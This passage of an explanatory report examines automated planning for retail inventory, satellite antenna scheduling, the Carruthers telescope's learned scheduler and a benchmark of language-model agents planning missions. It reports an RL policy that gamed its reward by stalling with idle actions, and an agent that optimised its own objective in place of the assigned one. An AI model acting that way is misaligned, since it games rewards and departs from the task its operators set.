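The formula also assumes that customers wait when a product is out of stock. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), a study by Amazon researchers, cites surveys suggesting that only 15% to 23% of shoppers are willing to wait. When sales are lost instead, an order-up-to rule is generally no longer optimal, and with long lead times, ordering the same quantity every time can even be better. This weakness is one of the better arguments for learning an ordering policy from data.

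### Sales are not demand

A shop cannot sell what it does not have, so its records show

$$\text{sales} = \min(\text{demand},\ \text{stock}).$$

During the unrecorded promotion, the shop with 113 sandwiches would sell about 111 a day on average, although customers wanted 130. Anyone forecasting from those sales would see only a modest increase.

This can also happen without a promotion. Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the planner orders 113. Sales can't exceed the stock, so they average 97 with a standard deviation of 16. If the planner treats those sales as demand, the next order is 108, which limits sales further. After two more rounds, the order is 103 and the probability of meeting all demand has fallen from 0.75 to 0.56. Researchers have described a similar "spiral down" in revenue management, which airlines use to decide how many seats to sell at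 each price.

Online retailers can estimate some of the missing demand. Amazon's method uses visits to the product page. If 1,000 visits while a product is in stock lead to 50 sales, the conversion rate is 5%, so another 400 visits while it is out of stock suggest 20 lost sales and a total demand of 70. The estimate is sensible, but a customer who returns three times to see whether the product is back counts as three visits. Alibaba instead extrapolates from the time of day when the product ran out. Physical shops have no page views, and they can use Alibaba's method only if they record when a shelf became empty.

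Hidden demand also makes it harder to evaluate a planner. In its field test, *ORPR* leaves out the cost of lost sales because JD.com could not observe what customers would have bought. Retailers can still count the days a product was out of stock, but this count treats a day without toilet paper the same as a day without toilet brushes, even if more customers wanted the toilet paper.

### Warehouses and shops need one plan

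Where to hold stock depends partly on the balance between reducing safety stock and serving customers quickly. Suppose four shops each sell the sandwich from the first example, and demand at each shop is independent of demand at the others. Each shop needs about 13.5 units above its mean demand, or 54 in all. A single warehouse serving all four would need only $0.674 \times 20 \times \sqrt{4}$, or 27, because high demand at one shop often coincides with low demand at another, but the stock would be further from customers. Once a unit has gone to one shop, it is also hard to use elsewhere, so a planner that fills each shop separately can leave one with too much while another runs out.

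JD.com has eight large regional warehouses, each supplying 5 to 13 smaller front warehouses closer to customers. If a front warehouse lacks a product, the regional one can send it, but at higher cost and usually more slowly. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem of stocking the front warehouses into choosing which products each one should carry and deciding how many units to send there every day.

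A front warehouse can fill an order only if it stocks every product in the order, so the most popular products are not always the best ones to stock. Suppose a warehouse has room for two products. Product A appears in 60 past orders and B in 55, but every one of those orders also includes a rarely ordered product. Another 40 orders contain only C and D. Stocking A and B would fill none of these orders, while stocking C and D would fill 40. One of JD.com's methods therefore removes the least frequently ordered products, discards every past order that contained them, and recounts how often the remaining products were ordered. In the example, removing the rare products eliminates all the orders for A and B, which leaves C and D.

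Shen and colleagues compared several methods on two weeks of orders from 18 front warehouses in May 2024. Ranking products by past popularity would have let the front warehouses fill 58.29% of orders, compared with 58.83% when ranking by predicted popularity and 60.50% when combining that ranking with the backwards method.

For the daily shipments, the planner first gives every warehouse in the region its safety stock, then fills each towards a target level, and keeps the rest at the regional warehouse. In a test on two regions, a learned model that set those levels met 58.59% of front-warehouse demand locally, compared with 57.55% for the better of JD.com's two earlier methods. But lost sales across the regions rose slightly, from 2.81% to 2.86%, because moving stock closer to some customers left less for others.

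JD.com has since introduced the system in all eight regions. Shen and colleagues report annual savings of about $6 million in holding and capital costs and $22 million in transfer costs. They do not state the baseline for these savings, so the tests on past data are better evidence, even though those tests showed smaller gains.

### How a small rise becomes a large order

Separate planning has another cost. An order-up-to rule replaces what the shop has sold and adds any change in the target, so if $d_t$ is demand in week $t$, the order is

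$$o_t = d_t + S_t - S_{t-1}.$$

Suppose a shop's target covers three weeks of demand, and its forecast is simply last week's sales. Weekly sales rise from 100 units to 110. The target rises by 30, and the shop orders 140. The warehouse uses the same rule, but has data only on the shop's orders.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Warehouse orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 140 | 260 |
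| 3 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A 10% rise in sales has led the warehouse to increase its order by 160% and then order almost nothing. This is the bullwhip effect, and it occurred even though everyone in the example followed their own rule correctly. If the warehouse based its forecast on customers' purchases instead of the shop's orders, it would order 170 in week 2 and 110 in week 3.

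Better forecasting also helps. If the target covers $k$ weeks, the forecast is the average of the last $p$ weeks, and demand is independent from week to week, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)} = \left(1 + \frac{k}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{k}{p}\right)^2.$$

With $k = 3$, forecasting from one week makes the variance of orders 25 times that of demand. Averaging over four weeks reduces this to 3.6 times, but the planner then takes longer to detect a real change in demand.

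Longer lead times can make the swings worse. If soup deliveries slow from five days to ten, the order-up-to formula adds about 500 tins to the next order. This is the right response for one shop, but if every shop does the same, the supplier's queue grows, lead times lengthen again and orders rise further.

Liu, Lin and colleagues report something similar at Alibaba in *AI vs. Human Buyers* (2023). During pandemic lockdowns in Chinese cities, its buyers placed panic orders, which led to the bullwhip effect. Algorithms that had learned how suppliers respond to large orders could reduce it. In Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example that doubling an order might lengthen the lead time by 30% and reduce the share of it that the supplier delivers by 20%. This response is a reason to order less, and a planner that treats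 the lead time as unaffected by its orders could over-order as badly as a panicking person.

### Forecasting first or learning the order directly

The methods described so far forecast demand and then calculate an order, an approach called predict-then-optimise. Staff can check the forecast separately from the order, so mistakes are easy to trace. But training only for accuracy penalises a forecast ten units too low as much as one ten units too high, although in the sandwich example running short costs three times as much as having the same number left over. The order calculation has to correct for this, which it can do only if the forecast includes a reliable estimate of its uncertainty. A learned policy can instead calculate an order quantity directly from the data.

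JD.com began using such a policy for some products in February 2020. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues calculated with hindsight what the best orders would have been on past ordering days, then trained a neural network to reproduce them from the information available at the time. They tested it that spring on 9,308 products in 12 distribution centres, with 61,430 orders over about a month. Compared with JD.com's existing algorithm, average holding, shortage and total costs were each more than 25% lower, and the stockout ratio was 34.6% lower.

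Madeka and colleagues point out a weakness in learning from hindsight, because someone who already knows demand never needs safety stock. In the sandwich example, the best order in hindsight equals demand, which averages 100, so a network that learned the average would order 100 instead of 113. Its training has to penalise shortages more heavily to correct this. The 2020 results suggest that JD.com's network worked well enough at first, but Shen and colleagues, who include JD.com staff, now say it "performs poorly under fluctuating demand".

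Amazon's researchers used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to develop a policy for ordering stock. They replayed past demand, prices and costs, assuming that Amazon's own orders do not affect these, and adjusted the policy to increase total profit. The policy was then tested in a randomised trial of 10,000 products over 26 weeks, which has the cleanest design of the published field tests. Stock levels were about 12% lower (plus or minus six percentage points) than under Amazon's existing system, with no detectable change in revenue.

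It is less clear that learning caused the improvement. In an earlier simulation on 19 weeks of unseen data, the newsvendor formula earned 65.5% of the profit possible with perfect foresight, and the learned policy earned 79.3%. Adding a simple adjustment for lead times to the formula raised its share to 74.3%, nearly two thirds of the way to the learned policy's result. The live trial used the ordinary newsvendor formula as its control, so some of the 12% might have been achievable without learning.

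*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), a follow-up by Amazon researchers, reports mixed results from three live trials at "a large e-retailer", each of which compared a trained policy with the production system. In one, stock fell by 15.2% but orders rose by 31.1%, with no clear change in sales or in the reward, the financial measure that the policy is trained to maximise. The other two used a policy trained with a more realistic model of how deliveries arrive. In these, the reward rose by 3.5% and 2.7%, and stock rose by 11.1% and 3.3%. Amazon's work therefore doesn't show that AI consistently reduces stock, though holding more can be worthwhile if the extra sales pay for it.

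Researchers compared algorithms with human buyers at Alibaba's Tmall online supermarket. From August 2020 to November 2021, the algorithms placed orders that buyers could not override. Chicago Booth reports that the algorithms did best on slow-moving products, and by the end they were ordering more than half of all products. The researchers estimate that, for goods with daily sales of $10 million, the algorithms would add $19 million to $31 million a year to profit, or 0.5% to 0.8% of sales. Products that people managed had larger orders and more stockouts during the disruption. But buyers ended up with the fast-moving products, which customers also tend to hoard, so part of that difference may come from the products themselves. Chicago Booth does not say how the researchers allowed for this.

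### What the newer policies borrow from the old formulas

These tests are several years old, and more recent work has moved back towards classical theory. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, another Amazon paper, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) build known properties of optimal ordering rules into the neural network. This was worth trying because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), earlier benchmark studies found that learned policies could match strong rules on some classic problems only after extensive tuning, and that specialised rules often beat them. Columbia Business School, where one of the *DeepStock* researchers teaches, says that many AI ordering systems fail in practice.

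In DeepStock, Alibaba's current system, the neural network does not choose the order quantity freely. It produces five weights $w$, which the planner multiplies by five numbers $f$: short- and long-term past demand, short- and long-term forecasts, and a constant. The weighted sum is an order-up-to level, and the order is

$$q = \max\{\,w \cdot f - \text{stock on hand and on order},\ 0\,\}.$$

This makes it harder for a badly trained network to order more of something that already fills the warehouse. In a test on 5,000 products from early 2025, the same learning method without this structure held stock for six days longer than DeepStock, and its share of days with stockouts was 10.1 percentage points higher. Amazon's method, which has no such structure, came much closer. Its best version had 2.2 points more stockout days than DeepStock but held stock for 2.8 days less. Alibaba treats one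 point of stockouts as equal to about two days of stock, so DeepStock did better overall by the equivalent of about a day and a half of stock. Because Amazon's method did nearly as well, the structure mattered mainly for the learning method that Alibaba uses.

In a live pilot in July 2024, stock turned over 9.5 days faster than for products outside the pilot, and stockouts fell too, but Alibaba had picked the pilot products because they were doing badly, and such products tend to improve anyway. When Alibaba extended the system to most products in April 2025, it compared the actual results with a simulation of the old algorithms under the same delivery times. Stock turned over one day faster for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts. These smaller gains are more believable, although they rely on the simulation being accurate. Alibaba estimates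 that they reduce its stock by 7% and save 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, excluding any savings on storage or markdowns.

By October 2025, DeepStock covered more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the most recent 90 days of data. Training data from August to October would not include the large November sales, so the policy would have to rely on the demand forecasts and promotion data it receives.

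*ORPR* describes a newer policy at JD.com that learns from an optimisation model and then from simulated trial and error. This training made it too cautious before a major sales event because ordinary weeks dominate the data, so the researchers trained it further on a small set of experts' decisions. In September 2025, JD.com tested the policy on 331 snack products. Their stock turned over 5.3 days faster than that of similar products under the existing algorithm, their holding costs were 30% lower, and they were in stock slightly more often. Adjusting for differences between the two groups a year earlier reduced the holding-cost advantage to about 18 percentage points.

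*ORPR* calls this gain causal, but the study's design doesn't support that claim. Managers chose the products, favouring those where staff rarely changed the planner's orders, and the researchers matched them with other products only on demand and turnover. The study's tests on past data are a better guide to choosing a method, because every method used the same demand forecasts. In those tests, the learned policy cost 9.7% less than JD.com's existing system, while a standard order-up-to formula with a better-fitting demand distribution cost 7% less than that system. The learned policy therefore cost only about 3% less than the formula. For a retailer with JD.com's volume, 3% may well justify the work. A smaller retailer would probably gain more from correcting its stock records and improving its forecasts.

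### Do retailers depend on these planners?

A shop with a few hundred products can order by hand, but Alibaba would struggle to. If it reviewed a million combinations once a week and spent a minute on each, it would need about 2,400 staff hours a day, or 300 people working eight-hour shifts. Before Alibaba automated these decisions, a single Tmall buyer could manage thousands of products, which suggests that many products got much less than a minute of review.

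Planning delays matter less than at an airport, because a shop can keep selling the stock on its shelves while the planner is down. Ordering the soup one day late would raise expected lost sales from about 10 tins to 63, out of the 1,300 that customers want. If the outage lasted a week, the shop would miss about a third of sales. JD.com's front warehouses can tolerate less delay because they need new shipments every day, and the company's earlier optimisation program could take hours to plan them. If those shipments stopped, the regional warehouses could still fill many orders, but JD.com would struggle to keep its promise of same-day delivery.

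In a calm week, either company could fall back on the order-up-to formula or reorder whatever it sold the week before. At this scale both methods need software, so these retailers depend on automated ordering, but not necessarily on a learned policy. Before a major promotion, reordering last week's sales would leave them badly short of stock. Alibaba's older predict-then-optimise system would be a better fallback, and Xie and colleagues say that a team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain it. They do not say in their account of the rollout whether Alibaba still keeps that system ready to take over.

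## Scheduling satellites from the ground

Ground staff have to solve two scheduling problems, allocating antenna time to satellites and deciding what each satellite observes and when. A satellite that misses its turn at a ground antenna may have to wait hours for the next one.

### Two problems that share a memory chip

A contact is a period in which a ground antenna exchanges data with a satellite. Operators use contacts to track the satellite, check its health, send it commands and often collect its observations. Let $x_{iat}$ be 1 if contact $i$ starts on antenna $a$ at time $t$, which is possible only if the satellite stays above that antenna's horizon throughout. If $w_i$ is the contact's priority, a common objective is

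$$\max \sum_{i,a,t} w_i\,x_{iat},$$

with each contact scheduled at most once. If a contact lasts $d_i$ and the antenna needs a set-up time $p$ beforehand, then at every moment $u$

$$\sum_i \;\sum_{t-p\,\le\,u\,<\,t+d_i} x_{iat} \le k_a,$$

where $k_a$ is the number of satellites the antenna can serve at once. For an ordinary dish, $k_a$ is 1.

Suppose a low-flying satellite P is visible only from Guam, from 10:00 to 10:12, and needs ten minutes of contact. Satellite Q is much higher, visible all morning from both Guam and Hawaii, and needs half an hour. Each contact requires ten minutes of set-up beforehand. If Q's operator books Guam for 09:45, the antenna is busy from 09:35 to 10:15 and P misses its pass. Moving Q to Hawaii lets both satellites make contact. If Hawaii is out of service, Guam can serve P at 10:00 and Q at 10:20. Either solution depends on Q's operator asking for half an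 hour of contact rather than a particular antenna.

Observations also have to fit into visibility windows, but each one changes what the satellite can do next. It has to turn towards the next target, so if observation $j$ follows $i$,

$$s_j \ge s_i + d_i + \tau_{ij},$$

where $s$ is a start time and $\tau_{ij}$ the time needed to turn. Turning towards a target may also point the solar panels away from the Sun, which drains the battery and can overheat equipment. Each image takes up memory until a contact sends it down, so the planner has to track the data on board:

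$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \text{recorded}_t - \text{sent}_t, \qquad 0 \le m_t \le M.$$

The observation schedule depends on the contact schedule, because a satellite with a full memory can't take more images until it sends some down. Suppose the memory holds ten images, each contact sends down eight, and the satellite has contacts at noon and 18:00. It can take ten images in the morning, send eight at noon, and take eight more in the afternoon. If another satellite gets the noon contact, the first satellite's memory stays full until 18:00, so it can't take the afternoon images.

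### The US Space Force's antennas

The US Space Force runs the Satellite Control Network, which serves more than 190 military, intelligence and civil satellites. According to the Government Accountability Office audit *Satellite Control Network* (2023), the network had 19 antennas at seven sites and handled about 450 contacts a day. Each antenna could serve one satellite at a time. Over a decade, the antennas were in use or under maintenance about 75% of the time. Space Force officials said commercial operators add capacity at 70%.

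Some of the remaining time is useless to a satellite on the other side of the world, so conflicts are common even when the network is not fully booked. From January 2021 to June 2022, the network's operators counted 15,780 "conflict deletes", or about 29 a day, in which two contacts clashed and staff had to decide which would go ahead. A priority matrix ranks contacts by purpose, such as an emergency, a launch or a routine health check.

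Some of the best remedies were to reduce requests and set-up times, which a scheduling method cannot do if it takes both as given. During the pandemic, satellite operators requested fewer contacts and use of the network temporarily fell to the 40% range, which suggested that many contacts had not been critical. The Space Force then asked operators to drop unnecessary requests, which by its estimate freed 12% of capacity. It also estimated that cutting set-up from ten minutes to five would free about 12 days of capacity a month.

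In *Managed Intelligent Deconfliction and Scheduling*, Stottler Henke, which makes the network's new scheduling software, attributes the frequent conflicts to the way contacts were chosen. Each week, staff at every satellite's control centre picked a handful of contacts by hand from hundreds of possible time segments a day, without considering what other missions needed. They sent their choices to the 22nd Space Operations Squadron in Colorado, which combined them. Under Space Operations Command's *Satellite Control Network* (2022), the directive that governs the network, the next steps are to identify conflicts, resolve them with the requesters, and publish a schedule that gives each activity an antenna and a time. The software for this dated from 1992.

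### Checking the five-minute claim

Stottler Henke's *Optimizing Satellite Communications* (2021) reports that ten earlier attempts to automate this work had failed, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The company studied how human schedulers resolved conflicts, then reproduced their methods in software. By September 2024, schedulers were using the result, now called the Advanced Scheduling Tool, to build daily schedules. According to Stottler Henke (2026), the tool fully replaced the 1992 system on 12 September 2025. The Space Force confirms in *Maj. Gen. Purdy highlights Space Force's acquisition transformation successes* that it has formally accepted the tool for operational use.

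Stottler Henke's *Planning and Scheduling* claims that the tool generates a 24-hour schedule in "just five minutes". In a 2026 press release, the company says the tool does this "within minutes" and reduces an operator's mental workload by more than 90%. Neither document describes a test, gives the number of requests or explains how workload was measured. In the release, the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jean Purgason, confirms that the tool is in service and that the network now has 18 antennas and more than 165,000 contacts a year, but she does not mention the scheduling time or the workload reduction.

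The speed is plausible, because a program scheduled the far larger job shop described earlier in only half an hour. But if the schedule computed in five minutes omits important contacts, staff could still spend hours negotiating over them. In 2023, officials told GAO that the tool would provide "limited" automation and need about as many schedulers as before. This forecast doesn't disprove the company's claim about workload, but it is a reason to want evidence for it.

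The Space Force could get that evidence by running the tool on past days' requests and comparing the results with the schedules staff produced. It would need to count the contacts each schedule served at each priority level and measure the time from the last request to publication, including manual corrections. The 29 conflict deletes a day provide a baseline for live use, as long as the comparison allows for changes in demand.

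GAO reported that a more automated successor, meant to eliminate the manual steps, was due in fiscal year 2028. The Space Force also planned 12 new antennas that could each contact 18 to 20 satellites at once. This raises $k_a$ in the model above from 1 to about 20, so one new antenna could hold about as many simultaneous contacts as the whole existing network. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Resets Modernization Plan for Its Aging Satellite Control Network* reports that the service has since changed how it will buy them, and ExecutiveGov's *Air Force SCAR Program Expands Commercial Satcom Strategy* reports that the service is now looking for commercial antennas and leased capacity. More antennas would reduce conflicts but also give the planner more options to compare.

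### NASA's network, where missions negotiate

NASA's Deep Space Network communicates with distant spacecraft through large antennas in California, Spain and Australia. It supports nearly 60 missions and has about 500 scheduled activities a week. The NASA inspector general's *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* (2023) found that demand for antenna time exceeds supply by as much as 40% at times. At that level, even a perfect schedule can meet only about 71% of the requested hours.

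Scheduling begins months ahead. Missions submit requests, and their staff negotiate until they have a schedule everyone accepts. Mission managers told the auditors that this process had been largely sufficient, but that it was time-consuming and became frustrating when something went wrong. In December 2022, a hardware failure in California stopped tracking there for 33 hours. Missions lost about 150 hours of contact and had to renegotiate the remaining time. Automated schedule repair could help most in this situation, by giving missions a revised schedule to start from.

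The Perseverance Mars rover's team reported at least seven occasions in 21 months when lost antenna time kept the team from getting the data it needed to decide where to drive, so the rover had to wait. When NASA launched its uncrewed Artemis I mission towards the Moon in 2022, the James Webb Space Telescope got less antenna time and had to collect lower-quality data.

The network has no list that ranks missions by priority, and the auditors recommended considering one. They cited the small satellites carried by Artemis I, more than half of which had serious problems. Those in trouble received priority on the network, which the auditors did not think was the best use of its time. NASA accepted the recommendation. Under a strict ranking, however, the lowest-ranked mission might get no time on the network in a busy week. A planner could avoid this by giving a mission's first hour of the week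 more weight than its tenth, but NASA would still have to choose the weights.

### What the Carruthers telescope has to observe

The Carruthers Geocorona Observatory is a NASA spacecraft that studies the exosphere, the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere. It launched in September 2025 and operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun. A learned policy generates its schedules. Zhang, Craig and Waldrop (2026), who built the system at the University of Illinois, describe it in unusual detail in *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling*.

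To measure the exosphere, scientists need to know how strongly the camera responds to each wavelength of light, which can change in space. They check it by photographing stars of known brightness. The camera has two channels, each with its own filter wheel, and ten combinations of channel and filter need calibrating. In the two months after 10 November 2025, 321 suitable stars were visible, more than the telescope had time to observe, so the planner has to choose which stars to observe as well as when.

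Both channels always point at the same target. Changing a filter takes 30 seconds, and turning to a new target takes ten minutes. The power rules depend on how far the panels turn from the Sun. In regime 1, the spacecraft gains power, while in regimes 2 and 3 it loses power. The main limits are:

- no more than eight hours in a row in regimes 2 and 3
- no more than eight hours a day in regime 2, and 12 hours every four weeks in regime 3
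- at least eight continuous hours in regime 1 in every 24-hour period
- only regime 1 within eight hours of a blackout, a period reserved for communications or manoeuvres

The telescope must also photograph Earth in a fixed sequence every day and run a special calibration after 21 to 24 hours of Earth imaging. The model includes antenna contacts only as blackouts at preset times. Zhang and colleagues name data volume as a general limit on space missions, but their published equations contain no constraint on memory or downlink.

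The objective is to calibrate the camera as accurately as possible. For each schedule, the software simulates 100 noisy sets of star measurements and estimates the camera's response from each. The cost is

$$J = \sum_{c,f,g,\lambda}\left(\hat\mu_{c,f,g}(\lambda) + \tfrac14\,\hat\sigma_{c,f,g}(\lambda)\right),$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average relative error and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation. The sum covers channels $c$, filters $f$, important wavelengths $\lambda$, and several ways $g$ in which the camera's response might have changed.

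### Activity blocks and forbidden actions

If the planner chose every image separately, it would have about 737,000 options at each step and make about 4,300 choices in two months, giving roughly $10^{25{,}000}$ possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues reduce this number by grouping images into activity blocks, sequences that the policy schedules as one unit. The block for a star contains all the exposures needed for a clear measurement, in a sensible filter order and with the necessary pauses. The planner then has 342 options at each step and makes about 900 choices, which reduces the number of possible sequences to about $10^{2{,}280}$.

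Most options are still forbidden at any given moment, for example because a block would run into a blackout or use too much power. The policy gives each option $k$ a score $z_k$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Before this step, a mask replaces the score of every forbidden option with a large negative number, which makes its probability effectively zero. For example, if three blocks have equal scores and one would break a power rule, that block's probability drops from a third to zero and the other two rise to a half each. The mask removes about 90% of options at a typical step and leaves roughly $10^{1{,}380}$ possible sequences. Without it, the same kind of learning never found a feasible schedule in the training time allowed.

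A mask can only block forbidden actions, so it cannot ensure that the policy carries out the required daily Earth sequence. That depends on choices the policy has yet to make, so training has to encourage the sequence with rewards.

### Training, stalling and 50 trial schedules

The policy learns by building schedules in 24 simulated missions at once, over ten million steps. At each step, its input is 359 numbers, including the time, the remaining power allowances and how often it has observed each star. It receives rewards for including the required sequences and large penalties for leaving them out.

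Rewarding good calibration is harder. Calculating $J$ only at the end gives the policy too little information about which choices helped, and calculating it after every star takes too long. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it every two simulated days, using one randomly chosen version of the camera's response, and reward any improvement. Later improvements tend to be smaller because the telescope has already observed many stars. To compensate, they multiply the reward by a factor that rises from 1 at the start to about 5 halfway through and 30 at the end.

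In an earlier version, the policy received only penalties for calibration error, and it learned to stall. The software always offers an idle action, which advances the clock by 30 seconds, so that at least one option is available. The policy chose this action repeatedly because it postponed the next penalty, and reinforcement learning usually gives later penalties less weight. With a discount of 1% per decision, for example, a penalty of 10 counts as only 3.7 after 100 idle actions, which take only 50 minutes on the spacecraft. The discount depended on the number of decisions, but the mission needed the policy to use time well.

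Stalling didn't break any of the power rules, so checking those rules would not have caught it. Zhang and colleagues fixed the stalling by rewarding improvement and adding a small penalty for each idle action. The average number of steps needed to fill a schedule then fell from about 2,000 to 1,700 during training.

The trained policy still chooses partly at random, so each run produces a different schedule. The software runs it 50 times, discards infeasible schedules and keeps the one with the lowest $J$. Across the experiments, 99% of schedules were feasible without corrections, and the rest lacked some required imaging. If failures were independent, about 40% of batches would contain at least one infeasible schedule, but the chance of all 50 failing would be negligible. However, failures may not be independent, because all 50 schedules come from the same policy and one bad training run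 could affect them all.

### How good are the schedules?

Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with three simple methods that all used activity blocks and placed the required observations first. One filled the gaps with random stars. The other two chose the star that would most reduce uncertainty about the camera's response, measured either as total variance (A-optimality) or as the volume of the range of likely responses (D-optimality).

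| Method | Cost, one month | Time on stars | Cost, two months | Time on stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stars | 289.56 | 52.0% | 270.48 | 36.9% |
| A-optimality | 268.03 | 51.1% | 260.41 | 35.7% |
| D-optimality | 283.31 | 52.9% | 252.64 | 37.2% |
| Learned policy | 256.98 | 43.8% | 189.94 | 30.7% |

The learned policy's cost was 4% lower than that of the best simple method over one month and 25% lower over two. It also spent less time on stars. Its share of time on them was five percentage points lower than A-optimality's, which over two months gives the telescope about three more days to observe Earth.

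The simple methods, however, could not place all the required observations, so people had to adjust the schedules by hand. Until the last required observation, these methods could fill gaps only with stars in regime 1, while the learned policy could use any star that the mask allowed. They also picked one star at a time and never revised earlier choices. A local search that swapped stars and recalculated $J$ would have been a stronger test of the learned policy.

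The more important omission is a comparison with an optimisation solver. Zhang and colleagues say the problem is far beyond constraint programming and mixed-integer optimisation, partly because there are so many possible sequences, but they did not run either method. Size alone is weak evidence, since the program in Albrecht and colleagues' study came close to a proven bound on a job shop with far more combinations. Activity blocks would have made the problem smaller for a solver too. $J$ may be the real difficulty, because it comes from a simulation and is hard to write as linear equations, but Zhang and colleagues could have had a solver optimise a simpler measure and used $J$ only to compare the finished schedules. The results show that the learned policy beats three simple rules, but without a solver comparison they do not show whether learning was necessary.

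### Replanning in six hours, and two rounds of checks

Before launch, the team rehearsed a late change in which a blackout moved by three days and made the existing schedule infeasible. The scientists had 12 hours to produce a new one. They changed the blackout in the mask, retrained the policy, and about six hours later had a conflict-free schedule that needed no manual corrections. On one workstation, training takes about five hours and the 50 trial schedules take half an hour.

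Retraining means the policy doesn't have to handle every possible change in advance. Earlier changes to the power limits and pointing rules had taken people days to work through. But the published evidence is a single rehearsal, and if the first attempt had failed, there would have been time for only one more. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of the old schedule remained. Unlike schedule repair, retraining starts again and may move observations that the blackout never affected. Six hours is quick enough for a telescope with a schedule of several weeks, but not for a satellite that has to photograph a new wildfire on its next orbit. Some spacecraft replan on board for this reason.

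Activity blocks also make schedules easier to check. Staff first check each block against the instrument's rules, and repeat this only if the block changes. Then they check that the sequence of blocks stays within the power and heat limits. The mission operations team and the science team each validate the final schedule before sending it to the spacecraft. Scientists said in internal reviews that blocks were much easier to follow than thousands of separate images.

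Like the similar claim for Hong Kong's SAS, Zhang and colleagues' claim that masking gives "absolute guarantees on spacecraft health" goes too far. The mask enforces only encoded rules, and the power rules came from models made before launch. If the panels produced less power in flight than those models predicted, the mask would allow observations that the battery could not support. Staff who checked the schedule against the same models would also miss the error.

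According to Zhang and colleagues, the policy has been the mission's default scheduler since launch and had run for six months when they wrote. Routine use for that long is stronger evidence than a simulation, but they do not say how often staff rejected or changed its schedules. The code is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

### Language models as mission planners

Carruthers needed a specialised system that took months to build. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language-model agents could plan space missions from written instructions. These agents are language models with software that lets them read files and write and run programs.

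The benchmark has seven kinds of task. Some involve choosing observations or allocating antennas, while others also require designing a group of satellites. Wang and colleagues tested five agents on 35 cases, five of each kind, that they had kept separate from the training cases. Each agent had two hours on eight processor cores, with standard scientific and optimisation libraries but no ready-made planner. Agents could test draft plans with a validation tool. An independent checker then recalculated visibility, pointing and use of resources for the final plans, and gave invalid ones a score of zero.

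GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 produced valid plans in all 35 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34, Claude Opus 4.6 in 26 and MiniMax M2.7 in 23. The scores below are averages over five cases, and higher is better. The last column uses the best available conventional result for each case.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Best of the five agents | Conventional solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Earth observations | 72.9 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
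| Selecting photographs | 61.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Allocating antennas | 69.5 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Covering a region | 72.1 | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Stereo images | 68.9 | 68.9 | 96.1 |
| Satellites for frequent revisits | 69.6 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Relay satellites | 64.9 | 64.9 | 61.8 |

The best agent for each task beat the conventional result in four of the seven tasks. But an operator has to choose an agent before knowing which will do best, and GPT-5.4 alone beat the conventional result in only three. Its largest lead was in allocating antennas, where the conventional scores came from earlier publications rather than new runs under the same time limit. Each task had only five cases, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better.

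In stereo imaging, a valid plan can still be useless, because the task needs two overlapping images of the same place from suitably different angles. Kimi's plans broke no rules, but their images often did not overlap properly, and it scored 0.25 out of 100. Claude sometimes optimised an objective of its own instead of the one it was given. These problems were partly due to the benchmark's documentation, which was ambiguous about which sideways direction counted as positive.

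The agents did best when they wrote a planning program, compared its results with the checker's and adapted the search to the case. No agent in the study controlled a real satellite, and the scores are probably out of date because several of these models already have successors.

### Do satellite operators depend on these planners?

The Satellite Control Network depends on its scheduling software, though perhaps not on automatic conflict resolution. For three decades, its staff scheduled hundreds of contacts a day with a system that left most of the decisions to them. If they spent ten minutes on each of the 29 contacts deleted each day because of conflicts, the work would take about five staff hours, not counting conflicts they resolved by moving a contact. But the old system is gone, and every request for support now goes through the new one, according to a contract notice reproduced in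 HigherGov's *Satellite Advanced Scheduling Tool*. Stottler Henke says the new system has backup copies that take over automatically, which would help with a computer failure but not with a fault that all the copies share. In an outage, antennas could presumably follow the published schedule until emergencies and launches made it out of date. Neither the company nor the Space Force has published an account of any rehearsal of manual scheduling since the change.

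Allocation on the Deep Space Network depends mainly on people, because missions still negotiate to settle their conflicts. Negotiation works because the network has only 500 activities a week, but it could stop working if demand grows as NASA expects.

Carruthers benefits from its planner but could probably operate without it. A two-month schedule contains 720 blocks, or about 12 a day, and staff have corrected simpler schedules by hand for the comparison. The best of those met every requirement, though its calibration cost was a third higher. Time would be the problem in an emergency, because manual changes used to take days and the rehearsed deadline was 12 hours. The telescope could idle safely while staff worked on a new schedule, but it would miss observations.

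Operators of large groups of Earth-observing satellites are likely to depend much more on automated scheduling. The benchmark's cases of this kind have up to 28 satellites and nearly 2,000 tasks in 12 hours. At one minute per task, making a single schedule by hand would take about 33 staff hours, and each choice would still affect which other tasks the same satellite could complete.

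## Planning on board the spacecraft

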